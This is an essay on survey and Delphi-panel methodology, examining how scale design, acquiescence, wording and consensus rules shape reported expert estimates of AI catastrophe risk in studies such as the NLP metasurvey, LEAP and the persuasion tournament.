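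The main argument for a neutral option is that some people really are neutral. A researcher may have read the arguments for and against AI catastrophe and found them equally good. The metasurvey has an option for people who know too little and another for people who dislike the question, but none for her. Sturgis and colleagues found that such people were a minority of those who chose the midpoint, but still enough to justify including one. They would label it differently, because "neither agree nor disagree" is also true of someone with no opinion. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic (2000), in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, also recommend a middle option, on the grounds that it improves data quality.

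Leaning one way is also different from holding a weak opinion. Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas asked people in the middle whether they leaned one way. Combining those who did with people who had taken a mild position from the start made the measure of opinion less valid, meaning that it was less closely related to other things it should predict. The metasurvey's "weakly agree" option combines the same two groups.

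The metasurvey's analysts had to add a midpoint to the scale to calculate how opinions on different statements were related. They placed everyone who had opted out, including people who had called the question ill-posed, between "weakly disagree" and "weakly agree". Excluding these people gave nearly identical correlations, but the need for a midpoint shows how hard it is to analyse opinions without some place for people who have not taken a side.

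The number of steps on the scale seems to matter less than what the middle one means. In research by Alwin that Sturgis and colleagues summarise, four-point and five-point scales measured opinions about equally consistently. Three-point scales did worse than two-point scales, perhaps because people weren't sure what the middle answer meant. Seven-point scales did worst of all, so an organiser who chooses one because it looks more precise may get less precise answers.

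The length of the scale can also change who counts as agreeing. A panellist who mildly supports a statement might tick 4 on a five-point scale and 6 on a nine-point scale. If the organisers count 4 and 5 as agreement on the short scale but only 7 to 9 on the long one, this panellist counts as agreeing only on the short scale.

For a Delphi panel, the best solution is probably a neutral option with a follow-up question. Organisers could ask everyone who chooses it whether they lean one way, find the arguments balanced, or don't have an opinion. In the example with 100 experts, they could then report that 40 agreed and 15 more leaned towards agreeing. Follow-up questions are expensive in a large public survey with interviewers, but a few dozen panellists who have already agreed to fill in several questionnaires can easily answer an extra question.

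It is worth the trouble because a reported majority of 55 percent may sway panellists in the next round, even though 15 of the 55 people in that majority would have preferred not to take a side.

### People who agree with anything

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues found it in answers to agree-or-disagree questions both with and without a middle option, so removing the midpoint does not eliminate it. It was stronger among older, less educated and female respondents, and correcting for it made the answers considerably more valid.

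Organisers can measure acquiescence by giving a random half of respondents a statement and the other half its exact opposite. Suppose 32 percent of researchers think an AI catastrophe is plausible and 68 percent think it isn't, but a tenth of each group will agree with any statement. On a forced-choice scale, about 39 percent will agree that a catastrophe is plausible (0.9 × 32 + 10), and about 71 percent will agree that it is not (0.9 × 68 + 10). The total is 110 percent, and the extra 10 points come from the people who agree with anything. Without the reversed statement, organisers could not tell that 39 percent was too high.

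The metasurvey had no such check, so acquiescence may have raised its 36 percent. The team considered showing respondents different versions of each statement, but thought this would make the analysis too complicated. Michael and colleagues also argue that the direction of a statement matters, because people who would attack an opinion wouldn't always defend its opposite. Someone might reject both "AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe" and "AI could not plausibly cause a catastrophe" because she thinks nobody knows. This is a fair argument for a survey meant to map the camps in a debate, but with only one version of each statement, readers can't tell how much of the 36 percent comes from acquiescence. The amount is probably small, since published researchers are much better educated than the general public.

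A question can also favour one side without using an agree-or-disagree scale. Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005) describe an experiment in which one version of a question asked only whether people favoured a proposed law, and the other added "or do you oppose such a law". Support was 38.3 percent with the first version and 29.4 percent with the second, although the added words only reminded respondents that they could be against the law. A panel on AI risk could also name both sides by asking "How plausible or implausible is it that AI will cause a catastrophe?", with answers from "very plausible" to "very implausible", so that nobody has to agree or disagree with the organisers.

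### "Plausible", "concerned" and "overstated"

Even with a perfect scale, the result depends on what people think the statement means. The statement on catastrophe drew a lot of criticism in the metasurvey's comment boxes. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong, and would have agreed with a milder version. Others objected to the word "decisions", arguing that people are responsible for whatever an AI system does because its choices all go back to human choices about training data, design and use.

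Respondents also pictured different disasters. Some called the statement ridiculous because nobody would ever hand an AI system the "big red button". They had read it as a claim that AI would start a nuclear war, although the statement mentioned nuclear war only to indicate how large the catastrophe could be. Others thought an AI system with a minor role, such as supplying one of several warning signals, could make a mistake that set off a catastrophe during an international crisis.

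Michael and colleagues conclude from the complaints about "nuclear war" that 36 percent is an underestimate of how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably right if it includes concern about smaller harms. The figure isn't necessarily too low for catastrophe itself, because the word "plausible" may have raised it. They also point out that some people read "plausible" as "possible" and others as "likely". A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent could therefore agree with the statement while one who puts it at 20 percent disagrees.

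The respondents' other answers suggest that many who agreed did not mean that a catastrophe was likely. Twenty-three percent of respondents agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that their field's future impact would be good. They may have thought the danger was real but small, or that the benefits would outweigh it.

The distinction often disappeared in reports of the result. IT-Online printed the statement with "possible" in place of "plausible", which makes it very hard to reject. Fortune (2023), which took the figure from Stanford University's annual AI report, described the 36 percent as "warning" of a nuclear-level catastrophe, though they had only ticked "agree" or "weakly agree" beside a sentence somebody else had written. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the survey's own organisers, has a title that ends "major catastrophe plausible", although most of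 the respondents who took a side had disagreed with that claim.

Michael and colleagues treat the answers as something between beliefs and signals. A respondent may agree with a statement because she thinks it is true, because she thinks her field takes the danger too lightly, or because she recognises it as the slogan of a camp she likes. Her answer could therefore change over a few years because the rest of the field's views had shifted, even if her estimate of the danger stayed the same.

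Other statements about catastrophe test different beliefs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of AI experts, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each cite a figure from the same group of experts. The two figures add up to 120 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent of the experts agreed with both statements.

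Some of that overlap could be acquiescence, but the two opinions are also compatible. Even a small chance of a terrible outcome may be reason enough to agree that researchers "should be concerned." Whether the risks seem "overstated" depends on what the respondent has heard other people say about them. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and mostly hears people say 10 percent, while another puts it at 20 percent and mostly hears people say 50 percent. The two could give identical answers, agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible, that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, although one puts the chance twenty times as high as the other.

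## When can a panel be said to agree?

Panellists rarely all give the same answer, so organisers need a consensus threshold, a rule for how close the answers must be to count as agreement. There is no standard threshold, so the same ratings can count as agreement in one study and disagreement in another.

The eleven members of the invented panel gave the statement about an AI system killing a million people before 2050 final ratings of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Organisers mostly use four kinds of rule to decide whether a panel agrees, and the table applies a typical version of each to these ratings.

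| Rule | Requirement | This panel | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agreement | At least 75% rate it 5 or higher | 64% | No |
| Narrow middle range | Interquartile range of 2 points or less | 2 points | Yes |
| Closeness to the median | At least 90% within one point of the median | 73% | No |
| Stability | Same median in the last two rounds | 5 both times | Yes |

The panel passes the middle-range rule because the ratings of 2 and 3 fall outside the middle half. Stability only means that the answers have stopped changing, which can also happen while a panel is still divided.

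### What organisers do in practice

Most organisers say a panel agrees when a set share of its members agree with a statement. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found some version of this rule in 81 percent of them. The required share was usually 70, 75 or 80 percent, but it ranged from 40 to 100. Some organisers counted only the top answer on the scale as agreement, while others counted the top two. In 12 percent of the studies, the reviewers couldn't tell which answers counted.

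The labels vary as well. If 72 percent of a panel agrees with a statement, that would be "high" consensus under one scheme Schifano and Niederberger mention and only "majority agreement" under another. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* would class it as "moderate" consensus, and classes 51 percent as "weak consensus".

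A few consensus rules barely measure agreement. Shore, Lefebvre and colleagues (2015) asked 39 experts what a surgery curriculum should contain, and defined consensus as a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80. Alpha measures consistency and has a maximum of 1. If they calculated it across experts, it shows whether the experts ranked the items in a similar order, and it rises with the number of experts. With 39 experts, an average correlation of only 0.1 between pairs of experts' ratings is enough to reach 0.80.

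Organisers often don't report having chosen their rule before seeing the answers. In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus in 86 of them, but only 42 of those had set a threshold in advance. Practice doesn't seem to have improved much since. In Schifano and Niederberger's more recent sample, 36 percent of the studies reported fixing the definition beforehand, 3 percent fixed it afterwards, and 61 percent didn't report the timing. Some of that 61 percent may also have fixed it in advance. But the reviewers had already excluded studies whose definition of consensus was unclear, so their figures probably make practice across the field look better than it is.

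The timing matters because an organiser who has already seen the ratings can pick a rule that gives the desired result. The organisers of the invented panel could announce either consensus or disagreement from the same answers. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018) warn about this in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, they argue that the choice of measure can dramatically change a study's conclusions, so organisers should register their analysis plan publicly before they start. The CREDES checklist for Delphi studies, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, also includes setting a threshold in advance and having a plan for items that don't reach it.

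Organisers can register a threshold without announcing it to the panel, and they have some reason to do so. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group when they saw agreement above 75 percent. When agreement was below the threshold, some seemed to deliberately vote against the majority.

### Three versions of one rule

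In their study of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues asked panellists to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for addressing it. For these ratings, their methods section defines consensus as at least 90 percent falling within one point of the median and more than 60 percent falling exactly on it. They thought that requiring 90 percent of experts to choose the same answer would be too strict, but that counting an even split across three answers as consensus would be too lax.

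Suppose 100 experts' ratings split 3, 22, 50, 22, 3 across the five answers. The median is 3, and 94 ratings are within one point of it, so the panel passes the one-point test. But only 50 percent of the experts chose 3, so the panel fails the 60 percent test and has not reached consensus.

The results text and the chart notes give only the one-point test, and by that test this panel would have agreed. A supplement on the study's design gives a third version, which requires more than 50 percent of the panel to choose the median answer.

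| Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | One-point test only | Also over 50% on the median | Also over 60% on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 22, 50, 22, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 3, 20, 55, 19, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0, 33, 34, 33, 0 | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows the even three-way split that the team wanted to exclude. If the team used only the one-point test, it would count that panel as unanimous.

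The paper doesn't make clear which version the team applied, but one detail hints that it used the one-point test alone. For most risks, Saeri and colleagues report consensus that companies supplying computing power and data are "minimally vulnerable", a median rating of 2. Under the rule in the methods section, more than 60 percent of the experts would have had to choose exactly 2 for each of those risks. That is possible after two rounds of feedback, but demanding. Recounting the ratings in the public data should show which version the team used. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the website that presents the results, marks "expert consensus" with checkmarks but doesn't state the rule beside them.

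### The same rule on a different scale

The one-point test is stricter on longer scales and when the median is at either end of the scale. On a five-point scale, "within one point" of the median covers three of the five answers when the median is 2, 3 or 4, but only two when it is 1 or 5. On a nine-point scale, it covers at most three of the nine.

The one-point test is weaker on a four-point forced-choice scale, where three of the four answers count as agreement unless the median is at one end of the scale. If 48 panellists choose "weakly disagree" and 52 choose "weakly agree", the median is "weakly agree" and everybody is within one point of it. The panel agrees completely by this test, although it is almost evenly divided on whether the statement is true.

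Rules that require a set share of the panel to agree have the same problem. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020), 87 patients awaiting knee replacements rated 19 possible goals of the operation on three scales. A goal counted as agreed if at least 75 percent of patients put it in the top category. Fourteen goals passed on the three-point scale, six on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. With a threshold of 90 percent, the counts were four, zero and 11.

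The nine-point scale produced the most agreement because its top category included 7, 8 and 9, while the five-point scale's included only "very important". For the goal of regaining strength, 93 percent of patients chose the top category on the nine-point scale and 61 percent on the five-point scale. These were patients rather than experts, and they saw no feedback, but the width of the top category would affect agreement in a panel of AI researchers in the same way.

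### Why experts seemed to agree on the extremes

Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable and differ on mid-level judgements. When the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", the panel reached consensus 81 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when the median was "moderately vulnerable".

The one-point test covers more answers in the middle of the scale than at the end, so it should make consensus easier in the middle and can't explain the gap. But the end of the scale has another effect, which makes consensus easier there. Suppose that of 100 experts, 36 hold a central opinion, 24 are one point away on each side, and 8 are two points away on each side. If the centre is 3, the counts for ratings 1 to 5 are 8, 24, 36, 24 and 8. Only 84 percent of the ratings are within one point of the median and 36 percent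 are on it, so the panel fails every version of the rule.

If the centre moves to 5, the 32 experts who would have answered 6 or 7 also choose 5, because the scale goes no higher. The counts for ratings 1 to 5 become 0, 0, 8, 24 and 68. With 92 percent of experts within one point of the median and 68 percent on it, the panel passes every version. The experts disagree as much as before, but the scale no longer records half of their disagreement.

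Disagreement also tends to put the median in the middle. On a five-point scale, a median of 3 can come from experts who all chose "moderately" or from experts scattered from 1 to 5. A median of 5 requires more than half the panel to choose 5, so it guarantees some agreement and always passes the supplement's 50 percent test.

Some of the gap could still be real, because experts may well find it easier to agree that the public is badly exposed to disinformation than to judge how exposed a specialised developer is. But both effects of the scale would produce a gap anyway, so 81 against 14 percent is weak evidence of such a difference. Saeri and colleagues call their threshold conservative and write that items meeting it reflect "genuine agreement rather than artefacts of aggregation", but the example shows that even the strictest version doesn't guarantee this.

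### When the answers stop moving

A stability rule can show when another round is unlikely to change the result, but it works best alongside a rule about agreement. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* required 75 percent of the panel to endorse an item in two consecutive ratings. *Initial validity and reliability testing of the SGBA-5*, a study of a questionnaire, combined a 75 percent threshold with a statistical test of whether answers had changed between rounds. It also allowed the organisers to stop and report a stable lack of agreement if the spread of answers, relative to their average, had almost stopped changing.

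Stopping once answers are stable would suit AI catastrophe, where a panel may well settle into lasting disagreement. But Schifano and Niederberger found this rule in only 9 percent of the studies they reviewed, while 30 percent stopped after a preset number of rounds and nearly half gave no clear criterion. They also note that many organisers drop items from later rounds once the panel agrees on them, which makes it impossible to check whether the agreement would have lasted. Saeri and colleagues considered a stability rule but thought it harder for readers to interpret. Their pre-filled forms would also have made it hard to apply, because an answer that a panellist left untouched would look the same as one they had reconsidered and kept.

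A median can stay stable while individuals are still changing their minds, because movements in opposite directions can cancel out. Answers can also change between rounds for reasons other than feedback. The knee patients answered twice within about two weeks without seeing anyone else's answers, and a quarter of their ratings on the five-point scale changed. At a threshold of 70 percent, the number of agreed goals on that scale rose from nine to 13, an increase that the organisers of a Delphi study would probably have attributed to feedback.

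Some rules are also easier to satisfy when panellists conform. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) simulated three-round Delphi studies and compared nine measures of consensus. Most of the measures depended strongly on how readily the simulated experts followed the group. The interquartile range depended little on this, but it was the measure most sensitive to the number of panellists.

### Two camps behind one number

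The interquartile range has a more serious weakness on subjects where experts form camps, because it can miss a minority that strongly disagrees. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* used a panel of 50 methodology experts and a preregistered rule that required a median rating of at least 6 and an interquartile range of no more than 2. A reviewer noticed that two of the items had received a rating of 1, the strongest possible disagreement, and asked why the rule set no minimum. Under this rule, an item would pass even if ten panelists chose 1, as long as the other 40 chose 7.

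Dissent matters more when the dissenters have something in common. Suppose 40 governance specialists on a panel agree with a statement about AI catastrophe and the other ten members, all machine learning researchers, disagree. Agreement is 80 percent, which meets most thresholds in use, so the organisers could report that "experts agree" even though every machine learning researcher on the panel rejected the statement.

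A chart of medians can make a split look like agreement. If 51 of 100 experts rate a group's vulnerability 5 and the other 49 rate it 1, the median is 5. On its website, MIT says longer bars in one chart mean "stronger expert agreement". But in the paper's version of that chart, bar length shows the median, so this divided panel would get the longest possible bar.

Averaging probabilities can also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues' main chart averages the points that panellists spread over five levels of harm. They note that the panel put many points on both the middle levels and catastrophe, and take this to suggest that experts were unsure how large the harm would be. But an average of 20 points on catastrophe could come from a panel in which everyone gave it 20, or from one in which a fifth gave it 100 and the rest gave it nothing. The averaged curve looks the same whether the panellists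 are all uncertain, as in the first panel, or all certain but in disagreement, as in the second.

Organisers should publish how many panellists in each field gave each answer. For probabilities, a plot with one dot per panellist would show whether the panel splits into distinct groups. Organisers should also list the items on which the panel did not agree and print the dissenters' reasons, since a reader who sees only the agreed items will overestimate how much the experts agree.

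### Agreement and accuracy

A panel can meet any of these rules and still be wrong, because the panellists may all share the same mistake. Schifano and Niederberger warn that when panellists answer without much thought, for example by choosing the middle of the scale, the result may be a consensus of "collective ignorance". Disagreement can at least show that some panellists are wrong. If half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and the other half at 50 percent, at least one half must be badly wrong.

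*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* finds little rigorous work on whether Delphi results are valid, partly because organisers use the method where data are scarce, which makes the results hard to check.

Some questions may have no correct answer. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about vulnerability, which better evidence could in principle resolve, from disagreement about responsibility, which depends largely on values. Experts who agree that developers should bear most of the responsibility give governments useful information about expert opinion, but no future event could prove them right.

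## Why do differently worded questions about catastrophe give such different numbers?

Two panels can seem to disagree about AI when they were asked about different events, and a single panel's answers can differ widely for the same reason. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. In spring 2026, its median expert put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. Both results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

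The table compares these questions with those in earlier studies and in the AI Impacts survey, which goes to researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

| Study | What counted | By when | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 answers | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or the top level in one of eight other areas | 2030 | 272 AI risk specialists | Up to 21.5% for a single risk (mean) |
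| LEAP, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts; superforecasters | 62%; 70% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Experts | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI experts; superforecasters | 12%; 2.13% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | AI experts; superforecasters | 3%; 0.38% |
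| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 11 concerned; 11 sceptics | 20%; 0.12% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No limit, or 100 years | 2,778 AI researchers | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| NLP metasurvey, 2022 | Harm at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | This century | 327 NLP researchers | 36% agreed it was plausible |

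The probabilities are medians, except in the first row. The 36 percent in the last row is a share of people, so it can't be compared with the figures above it.

### Matching the event

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as 50. Unsurprisingly, the same experts gave different answers to the two LEAP questions.

Differences in how the event is defined also explain much of the largest gap between two panels. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. That is at least 20 times the chance LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by the same year (0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress). LEAP also asked about a smaller event, which is a closer match because it has the same $100 billion threshold as the catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' study. LEAP's experts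 gave this event a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 15 percent chance by 2031.

This comparison is rough because the product of two medians is not a median and the definitions still differ. LEAP's definition requires only 50 deaths, but they must come from one event, while several of Saeri and colleagues' panellists added up five years of losses from many separate crimes. Even so, the two panels' views are probably much closer than their headline figures are.

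LEAP and the persuasion tournament asked about the same event with the same deadline, and the tournament's AI experts gave it a 12 percent probability. LEAP's experts gave a separate figure for each scenario, and if a panellist doesn't know how fast AI will progress, her overall estimate should fall between her two figures. That would put LEAP's overall figure below the tournament's, but not by a huge factor.

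Experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed even when they were asked about the same event. Both groups read the same definitions, which Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says took about six months to write and ran to as much as three pages for a single term (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The experts' median was still almost six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe, and eight times for extinction. On LEAP's smaller event, superforecasters gave the higher figure, 70 percent to the experts' 62. Although LEAP came four years later and did not have the same participants, the two results are consistent if superforecasters expect AI to do serious damage but doubt it will kill hundreds of millions of people.

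Similar wordings can also produce inconsistent answers, as in the AI Impacts survey, which randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and 10 percent when the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome. Respondents favour round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double a median. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes.

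### The ninth wave of LEAP

LEAP asks its members new questions roughly every month and plans to continue until 2028. It began with more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The ninth set of questions, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks.

For many of the questions, panellists gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity:

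| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

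The fivefold figure compares two scenarios that may differ in more than the speed of AI progress. A panellist might assume, for example, that progress would be rapid only if governments had decided not to regulate it. The difference between her two answers would then partly reflect the lack of regulation, and would overstate the effect of faster progress alone.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Vasco Grilo had wanted such a comparison for the study by Saeri and colleagues. With rapid progress, the experts' median estimate by 2100 was 15 percent for any cause and 10 percent for AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each panellist, and the median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress.

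If AI's 2 percent is about 30 percent of the total risk in the slow scenario, the total is around 7 percent. Going from slow to rapid progress then raises the total by about 8 percentage points and the risk from AI by 8. On this rough calculation, the experts expected rapid AI progress to increase the risk from AI but leave the other risks about the same.

The share of catastrophic risk that panellists attribute to AI depends on what they count as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, a pandemic in 2070 could count as an AI catastrophe because the laboratory where it started used AI, as almost every laboratory will by then. Those who gave AI a smaller share thought the main dangers from other sources would remain substantial even without AI. Two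 panellists could therefore expect the same disasters and still report very different shares.

Panellists thought the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would most likely come from a cyberattack or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The public gave this event a 35 percent chance, well below the estimates of both the experts and the superforecasters.

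Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. With slow AI progress, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the forecast for 2031 was $70 billion. Even with slow progress, total reported US losses from 2026 onwards would pass Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion threshold during 2029, though not all of these crimes involve AI.

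LEAP's question on democracy was much narrower than the "global democratic collapse" in that study's table of harms. An Economist Intelligence Unit index currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would.

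### A forecast of a vote

Combining the 2 percent and the 10 percent into a single forecast requires the probability of rapid progress. LEAP seemed to have published that probability in November 2025, when the institute announced the panel's first results. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress.

Instead of asking for those probabilities, LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress they had seen.

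Suppose a panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 20 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 85 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10 percent to choose it. She therefore forecasts that 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 10 = 25 percent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another panellist is certain that progress will be moderate, but he also forecasts 25 percent, because he thinks a quarter of his colleagues are easily impressed and will choose "rapid".

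The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared errors, which reward reporting the average, so the first panellist should say 25. If it had used absolute errors, she should have said 10, because she thinks 10 is by far the most likely share.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025), a contributor to an online forum, first objected to the report's scenarios. Even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and there was no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that the words "best matching" covered slower progress, and agreed to add them wherever the report gave the results. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The 2 percent risk by 2100 under "slow progress" is therefore not a forecast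 for a world in which AI stops improving.

Six days after the first edits to the post, Bouchard added that the answers didn't seem to be probabilities. If a forecast gives a candidate 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 80 or 90 percent. The report's author had defended presenting the figures as probabilities, citing research in which people predict one another's answers to questions that no outcome can settle. But after another forum contributor, titotal, took up the argument, the institute relented, and by 2 December it had corrected both the report and its announcement. The new wording was that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid".

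The correction made the description accurate, but it couldn't fix the answers. The question came with more than three pages of scenarios, and at least one participant later admitted he had given his own probability of rapid progress. If others did the same, the 23 percent mixes two kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

The organisers sensibly asked about the panel's votes because votes can be counted, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasts, whereas nobody will be able to prove in 2030 that progress was "rapid". A later wave asked a clearer question that a vote could also settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. (LEAP defined this as an affordable system that outperforms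 strong professionals at nearly all office work.) The experts' median was 80 percent. This figure is a probability, but it is the probability of a vote, not of the system's arrival. Someone who is sure that such a system will arrive, but doubts that the panel will agree it has, should answer below 100 percent.

### One in 20, or one in 15 million

The scenario question was hard to interpret because it was about the wrong thing. Another test suggests that people may not have a stable estimate even when the question is clear.

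The tournament's organisers surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited through the online platform Prolific. They first asked for percentages, as they had with the experts and superforecasters. According to Karger, they then went back to the same people with eight or ten examples of unlikely events and their probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This time people answered in the form "1 in X".

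| Median chance by 2100 | As a percentage | With examples, as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Both percentages had looked reasonable because they fell between the superforecasters' median and the experts' median. Karger wondered at first whether his team had needed to ask specialists.

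The test changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which had the larger effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages become awkward for chances below 1 percent because they need decimals. Few people would think to type 0.0000067 percent, but "1 in 15 million" is easy to write. However, some readers of the "1 in X" format take a larger X to mean a larger risk. That mistake may have scattered some of the answers, though it seems unlikely to explain a median X in the millions.

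People may have copied a low number from the examples. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. In that case, "1 in 30 million" measures their belief no better than "2 percent" did.

Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000 because she reasoned that stings kill more people than lightning does. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. There is no similar way to check an estimate of extinction. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that human extinction this century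 is 50 times less likely than a particular person's death by lightning. That would take great confidence about the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI over decades.

Grace doubts, for several reasons, that the effect undermines surveys of AI researchers. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant to give a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave figures that were similar to the others' or slightly higher, though they should have been lower if thinking about rare events reduces estimates. Finally, as far as Grace knows, only one survey has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

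The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public's median was also 5 percent rather than 0 or 1, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. The point about researchers who had thought more about the danger is better evidence, though people who believe the danger is large are also more likely to think about it.

Nobody appears to have replicated the result independently. At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the test on experts or superforecasters, and he described only one repeat, his own follow-up. The institute has since planned more work. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of asking about low probabilities among its five research topics, and Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that uses events with known rates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking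 produce more accurate answers than others. LEAP's organisers have also promised to publish tests of how wording affects their panel's answers.

Experts are probably less easily swayed than the public, because many have considered the question before and are used to small numbers. LEAP's experts were evidently willing to go below 1 percent, since their median for 2030 with slow progress was 0.08 percent. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If examples and a new format cut the experts' estimates only tenfold, the 2 percent by 2100 with slow progress would become 0.2 percent, and the 10 percent with rapid progress would become 1 percent. The risk with rapid progress would still be five times as high, so comparisons between two answers in the same format may be more trustworthy than either answer alone.

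### Probabilities and agreement ratings

Because numbers are this fragile, an agreement scale is safer in one respect. The people in the Prolific survey may have thought all along that extinction was very unlikely. If so, they would have disagreed with "Humanity will probably go extinct by 2100" on both occasions, and the organisers would have seen no change.

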